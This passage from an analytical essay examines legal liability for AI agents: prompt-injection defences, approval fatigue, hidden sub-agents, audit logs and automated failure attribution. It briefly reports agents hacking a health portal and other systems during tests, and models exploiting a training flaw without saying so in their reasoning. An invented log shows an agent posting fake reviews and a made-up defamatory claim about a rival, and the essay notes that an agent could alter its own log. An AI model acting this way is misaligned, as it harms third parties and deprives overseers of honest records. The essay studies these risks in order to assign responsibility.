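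In version D, the stranger's instruction arrived in a web page, which should have had no authority over the agent. Defences against this are improving. A testing company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts to plant instructions for three recent Claude models running with the automated check, and none succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a comparable check, followed 5.83% of the planted instructions. The comparison comes from a competitor of OpenAI, which has since updated its check. Still, a provider whose agent obeys any web page it reads will find it increasingly hard to argue that nothing better was available.

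### Do safeguards make a provider more exposed?

All of these duties require a provider to exercise control, and its lawyer might fear that this control exposes it to liability. Prodigy lost the *Stratton Oakmont* case because it moderated its message boards. A company that screens instructions and blocks actions can't easily claim to be a passive conduit, and the screening may give it the knowledge that makes it liable.

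The fear has some basis in current law. Control counts against a defendant in vicarious liability under both copyright and employment law, and a European host can lose its liability exemption by playing an active role. Under Ferguson's standard in the Rytr case, having reason to know about a customer's deception also counts against a supplier.

Other rules favour companies that take precautions. Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In a negligence case, a working safeguard is the best evidence of care. Mukherjee and Chang add that a developer could support its defence by documenting that it followed the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. PocketOS therefore could not use Railway's new 48-hour delay to prove negligence, but it could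 use the delay that Railway's website already offered before the incident.

The worry that intervening creates liability is weaker for an agent's acts than for hosted speech. Prodigy could have kept a distributor's protection by leaving other people's posts alone. A provider whose agent deletes a database has no such protection to lose, because the deletion was its own system's act, not someone else's speech. Ignoring what the agent does wouldn't change that. Blocking a deletion also isn't a material contribution, because it adds nothing unlawful to the deletion.

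Safeguards do create a legal risk when a company overstates them. Under American law, someone who volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable if people relied on the protection and were harmed. Crane quotes Cursor's advertised guardrails for this reason. A provider can reduce the risk by describing its safeguards accurately, as Anthropic did when it published the 17% miss rate. Although that figure might help a plaintiff show that Anthropic knew about the remaining danger, the miss rate would have been 100% without the check.

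### When a click transfers responsibility

Many agents ask a person to approve a step before taking it, and a provider will want to argue that the person who approved it is responsible. That argument is fair if the person understood the step, could refuse it and had time to think. Courts apply similar conditions to a patient's consent to surgery, where a signature means little if nobody explained the operation.

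Whether people understand what they are approving depends on what the screen shows. The command that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a string of characters beginning "3d2c42fb". If Cursor had shown Crane that command and asked for approval, he might not have known that it referred to his live database. The pause in the table would have saved the data only if the request had clearly identified what the command would delete.

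Approval also covers only the choices that the agent's request makes clear. If the coffee shop's agent shows the owner twelve reviews and asks to post them under made-up names, an owner who agrees has chosen the deception, and version B becomes version A. An owner who agrees when the agent asks only whether to "continue with the reputation plan" has not chosen anything beyond what they had already approved.

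A person can't really refuse an agent's action if the agent then finds another route to the same result, or if an employer expects them to approve hundreds of requests an hour. Some products don't require approval at all. Brinsa describes a worker who wants a draft reply to a complaint, but the application's developer has set the system to send replies without confirmation. The email could then disclose private information without the worker having approved it.

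In practice, people approve almost all permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and the figure was 97% in a later count in August 2026. This alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because a careful person would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Many of those rejections probably concerned taste rather than danger, though they suggest that people read a plan more closely than the fiftieth request to run a command.

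Anthropic then ran an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

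The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the command early on. They may have trusted the machine, misread the command or not cared, since a mistake in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. People protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Adding the testers' judgment would have blocked only six more.

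Even with those reservations, the experiment makes it hard for a provider to argue that a user's approval late in a long session is a reliable safeguard. A company that knows its users miss most dangerous commands should expect them to keep doing so.

The automated check may be safer than manual approval, but it shifts the decision to allow an action from the user to the provider's software. The check missed 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment, and if it lets one through in real use, the provider can't point to a user's click as it could with manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so a user who ignored that advice might share the blame.

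Some users choose to let agents act without approval. In Anthropic's February study, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, and experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

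The study also covered agents built by other companies, and 73% of their actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. That is probably an overestimate, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

### The moral crumple zone

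The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and for which the pilots received much of the blame. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so pilots used to supervising the automation suddenly had to fly the aircraft with confusing information.

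An approval button can put a user in the same position. Suppose the coffee shop's agent asks the owner to approve sixty steps in an evening, and step fifty-four posts the false review. The provider has a record of the owner's approval, even though the owner may have clicked "yes" without reading the request. Blaming the owner would encourage providers to add more requests that people stop reading.

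The crumple zone idea doesn't excuse everyone closely involved in an accident. Crane chose to create the token and store it where an agent could read it, even if Railway made it easy to choose badly. To decide whether someone is a crumple zone, a court has to look at how much they could have done to prevent the accident.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements closely match the conditions of understanding and being able to refuse. The article only implies that people need enough time to intervene, but nobody can effectively oversee a deletion that takes nine seconds.

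Article 14 doesn't assign liability when oversight fails, and it applies only to uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A marketing agent for a coffee shop would normally fall outside it. The article also doesn't require a person to approve each step. Anthropic argues that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its experiment supports this argument, but the company also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

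### Sub-agents the user can't see

Users can't oversee an agent they don't know exists. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, CreatorBot launches its ScraperBots without telling the user, who sees only the request for a market report and, later, the report. The developer might argue that the user's failure to stop the scraping breaks the chain of responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang reply that the developer's design ensured the user wouldn't know about the scraping. The user's failure to stop it was therefore a foreseeable result of that design and can't be a superseding cause.

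The argument is convincing when the user had no way of finding out about the sub-agents. It is weaker if the product displays them and the user closes the window, and it doesn't apply to a deployer who read that the product launches sub-agents and gave it broad permissions anyway. A general warning in the manual would give the developer little protection, since under American product law a warning is not a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available.

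Sub-agents can also make an unauthorised choice look authorised. Inside a sub-agent, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the agent in version B decides to use fake reviews and tells a sub-agent to post them, that instruction looks like a direct order from the owner. An automated check that examined only the sub-agent would wrongly classify the case as version A.

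Anthropic therefore runs its check when Claude Code hands a task to a sub-agent, while the software can still compare the task with the user's request and block it. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case a web page or file has hijacked the sub-agent, but this second check only adds a warning. The first check is useful evidence that other developers could also block tasks at the handover.

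If users had to approve every action of every sub-agent, the problem of unread requests would return, and each additional sub-agent would make it worse. It is better for the parent agent to ask for approval before it delegates anything, by showing the user a plan that lists the sub-agents, what each will do and which accounts it will use. An owner who reads that a sub-agent will post customer reviews can then object.

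## Logs as evidence of who chose what

If the owner never objected to the agent's plan to post fake reviews, the provider will want to prove that the owner saw it. Months may have passed, and people remember poorly what they typed or clicked. The reviews don't show who chose to post them, because they look the same whether the owner ordered them, forbade them or never thought of them. Deciding whether the software was a tool or a contributor therefore usually requires an audit log, a record of the agent's instructions, permissions, actions and approvals that lets others reconstruct what happened.

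Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, relies on such records for his view that agents are only tools. At the Reuters event in Austin, an interviewer raised OpenAI's report to Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health portal. Ferguson replied that companies announce that agents "broke loose from our control", but that the audit trails show "they were instructed to go do things and they did it" (quoted in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan also quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story", and infers that companies now face a "de facto federal standard" for unalterable logs of who authorised each task. That inference goes too far because Ferguson was speaking at a conference, not issuing a rule, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*.

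Ferguson is right that records matter, but they won't always support his view. By OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, people told the agents to find hidden flags, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. An instruction in the log therefore proves little unless we know which of the five choices it covered.

### What to record

Each choice leaves its evidence in a different place:

| Choice | Record | What it can establish |
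|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system prompt and the user's instruction, word for word | What each person asked for or forbade |
| Method | The agent's plan, with everything it had read by then | Whether the method first appeared in an instruction, a web page or the model's output |
| Content | The model's full output | Which claims nobody else supplied |
| Target | Tool calls with their inputs and results | Where the target's name first appeared |
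| Go-ahead | The permissions in force, and each approval with the screen the person saw | Whether anyone had to agree, and to what |

The log should also identify the exact version of the model. A provider may replace a model within weeks, and an expert measuring how often the model posts fake reviews has to test the version the agent used. If the agent started sub-agents, each of their entries needs a link to the parent agent, so that nobody mistakes the parent's instructions for the owner's. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage" that runs from the source data to the effects of an action, with one entry for every handoff between agents.

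Records kept for debugging show only part of who chose what. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs that includes the agents' prompts and tools, each step's full input and output, and the result of each tool call. It is a good basis for a legal log, but it has no field for a person's approval, because engineers rarely need one to fix a program.

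Permissions are easy to forget because people set them before the task begins. Hennis imagines a sales team that gives an agent write access to its customer database and asks it to merge duplicates. The agent merges the records of two different customers, and one customer's history disappears. The tool call shows what the agent did, but only the permission record shows that the team let the agent change records without review.

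### A log of version B

The following invented log comes from version B, in which the owner asks for a higher rating and leaves the method open.

| Entry | Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:50 | Provider | Model version 4.2. System prompt: "Promote the customer's business. Avoid unnecessary questions." |
| 2 | 21:52 | Provider | Access to browser and shop email. Approval needed for payments only (default setting, unchanged) |
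| 3 | 21:55 | Owner | Instruction: "Our rating is 3.6. Get it up." |
| 4 | 21:56 | Main agent | Opens the review site's advice page. Full text saved: ask real customers; invented reviews are banned |
| 5 | 21:58 | Main agent | Plan: open new accounts and post praise as customers |
| 6 | 21:59 | Main agent | Starts sub-agent R1 to carry out entry 5 |
| 7 | 22:40 | R1 (parent: main agent) | Opens 12 accounts under made-up names |
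| 8 | 23:15 | R1 (parent: main agent) | Opens the rival's shop page. Full text saved: nothing about returned grinders |
| 9 | 23:17 | R1 (parent: main agent) | Posts a review stating that the rival sells repacked grinders as new. No approval requested |
| 10 | 07:30 | Main agent | Reports "12 reviews added." Owner opens the report at 08:10 |

A court would probably start with entry 3, which contains a lawful goal and no method. Fake reviews first appear in entry 5. They did not come from the advice page, which banned them. The ban counts against the provider because it was in the agent's context when the agent produced the plan. The rival first appears in entry 8, after R1 opened its page. Nobody gave the agents the claim about repacked grinders, and it was not in anything they read, so the model made it up.

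Nobody approved the review in entry 9. The provider would argue that the owner could have changed the default in entry 2. The owner would answer that the provider wrote both the default and the system prompt, which discouraged questions. The log can't show which of them was careless, but it narrows the dispute to that default and one sentence in the prompt. Entry 10 matters less for this case than for the next one, because it proves that the owner opened a report about new reviews, though not that the owner realised they were fake.

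If entry 3 were deleted, the court could still establish that the agents posted a false review, but not that the owner left the method open. An agent ordered to write fake reviews could have produced the same plan, and so could one ignoring a ban, so the court could not tell versions A, B and C apart.

If entry 4 is missing instead of entry 3, the owner's position is clear again, but it no longer follows that the software itself came up with the fake reviews. The agent read something before it made its plan, and the missing page could have contained a stranger's hidden instruction, as in version D. The provider can then blame an attacker whom nobody can identify or rule out.

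Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real logs. With complete records, a model that could search the log identified the responsible agent in 66% of failures and the exact step in 30%. After they removed the inputs to each step and the general information about the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so most of the loss came from not knowing what the agents had read.

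### Finding the step that went wrong

A long task may produce thousands of log entries, too many for a person to read easily. Researchers are therefore trying to automate failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault.

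The experts looked for the "decisive error" in each failed run. A mistake was decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes qualified, the earliest counted. This resembles the "but for" test that courts use for causation, under which a defendant's act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

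Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the agent most accurately when shown the whole log at once (53.5%), and found the exact step most accurately when it went through the log step by step (14.2%). On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Accuracy has since improved a great deal, though unevenly:

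| Source | Failures tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Natural (Who&When) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Natural (TraceElephant) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Natural (Who&When) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Planted (Who&When Pro, 300 runs) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | Planted (Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs) | not given | 90.9% |
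| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | Natural (TraceElephant) | not given | 27.1% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best result on the original test. In June, *FALAT* (2026) had identified the faulty step in 46.0% of the test's shorter, automatically generated runs and 29.1% of the longer, hand-built ones. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, but at step 16 another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, although the entry was available, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

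The highest scores in the table are less impressive than they look. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro consists of runs that originally succeeded but failed after an error was planted in them. Planting the error gives each run a definite right answer, but it can also leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two of the systems in the test and found that a simple classifier could pick out the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from the wording of one step at a time. Because the classifier never compared a step with the rest of the run, it could not have checked whether the step was actually wrong.

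*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports the 90.9% result, also relies on patterns of words and characters, and scores each step separately. That probably explains much of why its result falls to 27.1% on failures that nobody planted. A court should give more weight to the lower figure, because the errors that lead to lawsuits aren't planted either.

Processing logs is a smaller obstacle than it was. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects only the steps connected to the final result. It was slightly more accurate than the best earlier methods, while giving the model 66% to 90% less text to process. One of its tests used runs averaging 156 steps.

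Even a perfect method of this kind would not identify a defendant, because it looks for a mistaken step by an agent. In the log of version B, it might pick out the plan in entry 5 but would leave out the default in entry 2, which a person at the provider set. A method can also name the right agent without identifying what it did wrong. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 59.8% of cases but found the mistaken step in only 6.9%.

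Researchers also disagree about what "responsible" means. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the second because the run was recoverable until the check failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) would treat an automated finding as a proposal and have a person decide and sign the final attribution. That makes sense for courts, where an expert witness has to defend a conclusion under questioning.

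Often no single agent causes a failure. Of the 145 failures in three sets that *AUDITA* analysed, 138 had joint causes. In these, one agent produced a wrong answer and another, which combined the answers, let it through. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as information about a failure. The law can handle failures like these more easily than a test with one right answer can, because a court can hold several defendants liable for the same harm.

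### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include it. That reasoning is also model output, and it may leave out whatever produced the model's plan. If entry 5 began with "Asking real customers would take weeks," a lawyer would want to present that as the motive for the fake reviews, though it may not be what led to them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and looked for cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in their training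 in almost every case, but usually mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

Both models are nearly two years old, and later evidence is more encouraging about the risk that a model might disguise its reasoning from readers. In 2026, OpenAI researchers told models to control how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words, and the models succeeded far less often in their reasoning than in their final answers. That makes deliberate disguise harder, but a model can still leave an influence out of its reasoning without trying to hide it.

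Stated reasoning is still useful for finding where a run went wrong. When Xu and Gao removed it from one set of logs, three leading models became 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at locating the error. But the benchmark's makers had planted those errors by adding an instruction to the prompt, so the reasoning was likely to reflect them. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead and then test it. In version B, an expert could rerun the same model without the advice page, or without the system prompt's line about questions, and count how often it still plans fake reviews. When Chen and colleagues added reruns of this kind, accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the effort.

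### Who holds the log

The rival has none of the ten entries. The provider holds most of them, the owner may have a few, and either could be a defendant. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Anthropic searched its own transcripts after a competitor's disclosure and learned only in late July that its Claude models had been breaking into real systems during tests since April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and without Anthropic's logs they might never have known they had anyone to sue.

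A victim who sues can get some access to the records. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant records, and a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve them. If it loses electronic records through carelessness, a federal court can try to repair the damage to the other side's case. The court can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is tougher, because it requires a court to presume that a product was defective if the company fails to produce evidence it was ordered to disclose, unless the company proves otherwise.

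A company, or an agent with access to its own log, could also alter the log before it is handed over. A common protection is to add a fingerprint to each entry, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing the owner's instruction in entry 3 would then alter every later fingerprint. The company could recalculate them all, so somebody else needs to hold a copy of the latest one. Even then, fingerprints only reveal changes made after an entry was written, not actions the software never logged or approvals it recorded incorrectly.

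### The European logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The duties are in three articles:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 19** requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
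- **Article 26** requires the deployer to do the same with the logs under its control, also for at least six months.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change these periods. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but this year's amendment to the Act postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

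The articles leave large gaps for a court that wants to know who chose what. Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so a company could argue that it complied without saving the agent's plan or the screen on which somebody clicked "approve". The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. American states typically give people one to three years to sue for defamation, and the EU's product liability rules allow three years from when victims learn of the damage, its cause and who is responsible. A company could lawfully delete its log well before a claim arrives. The Act would not require anyone to keep a log for an agent that isn't high-risk, like the coffee shop's.

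### Identifying the agent

A log is little help to someone who, like Scott Shambaugh, doesn't know whose log to ask for. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures for such problems: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could tell a website only that it is dealing with an AI agent, or it could also name the system, its developer and its deployer. For agents that people run on their own, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power or tools could help provide this visibility.

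Blycha and colleagues explain that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and that a system authorised it to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and encouraging organisations to admit only registered agents. Someone planning harm won't register their agent, but a website could at least refuse it.

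Honest providers also have a reason to resist identifying their agents, as Perplexity did when it declined to label its shopping assistant for Amazon. Providers will avoid using an identifier if it mainly helps websites shut agents out. Legislators could make identification compulsory and limit the grounds on which websites may refuse an agent, but they would then have to resolve a commercial dispute as well as a safety problem.

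### Privacy and retention

A complete log also records private information. An agent that sorts a user's email may log messages from people who never agreed to deal with the agent, along with passwords and medical details. European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. People can often demand that a company erase data about them, but not when the company needs it to bring or defend a legal claim.

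Preserving logs as evidence can conflict with users' decisions to delete them. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The publishers wanted evidence of copying, but the order affected huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

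Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping some log entries longer than others. Instructions, permissions, approvals and model versions take up little space and are often less sensitive than the material an agent reads, so a provider could keep them for as long as people can sue. It could encrypt the full text of emails and web pages and delete it after a few months, unless somebody complains. Similarly, a registrar could record who is behind each agent's identifier and reveal the name only when a court orders it to.

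Under this compromise, the log of version B would still contain the owner's instruction in entry 3, but it might not contain the page in entry 4, which the court needs to tell the agent's own choice from a stranger's hidden instruction. If only the page's fingerprint were kept, the court could verify a copy that somebody else had saved, but could not recover the text. If the rival takes a year to discover the review, the court may be able to clear the owner of ordering it but still not know whether the idea came from the provider's software or from an attacker.
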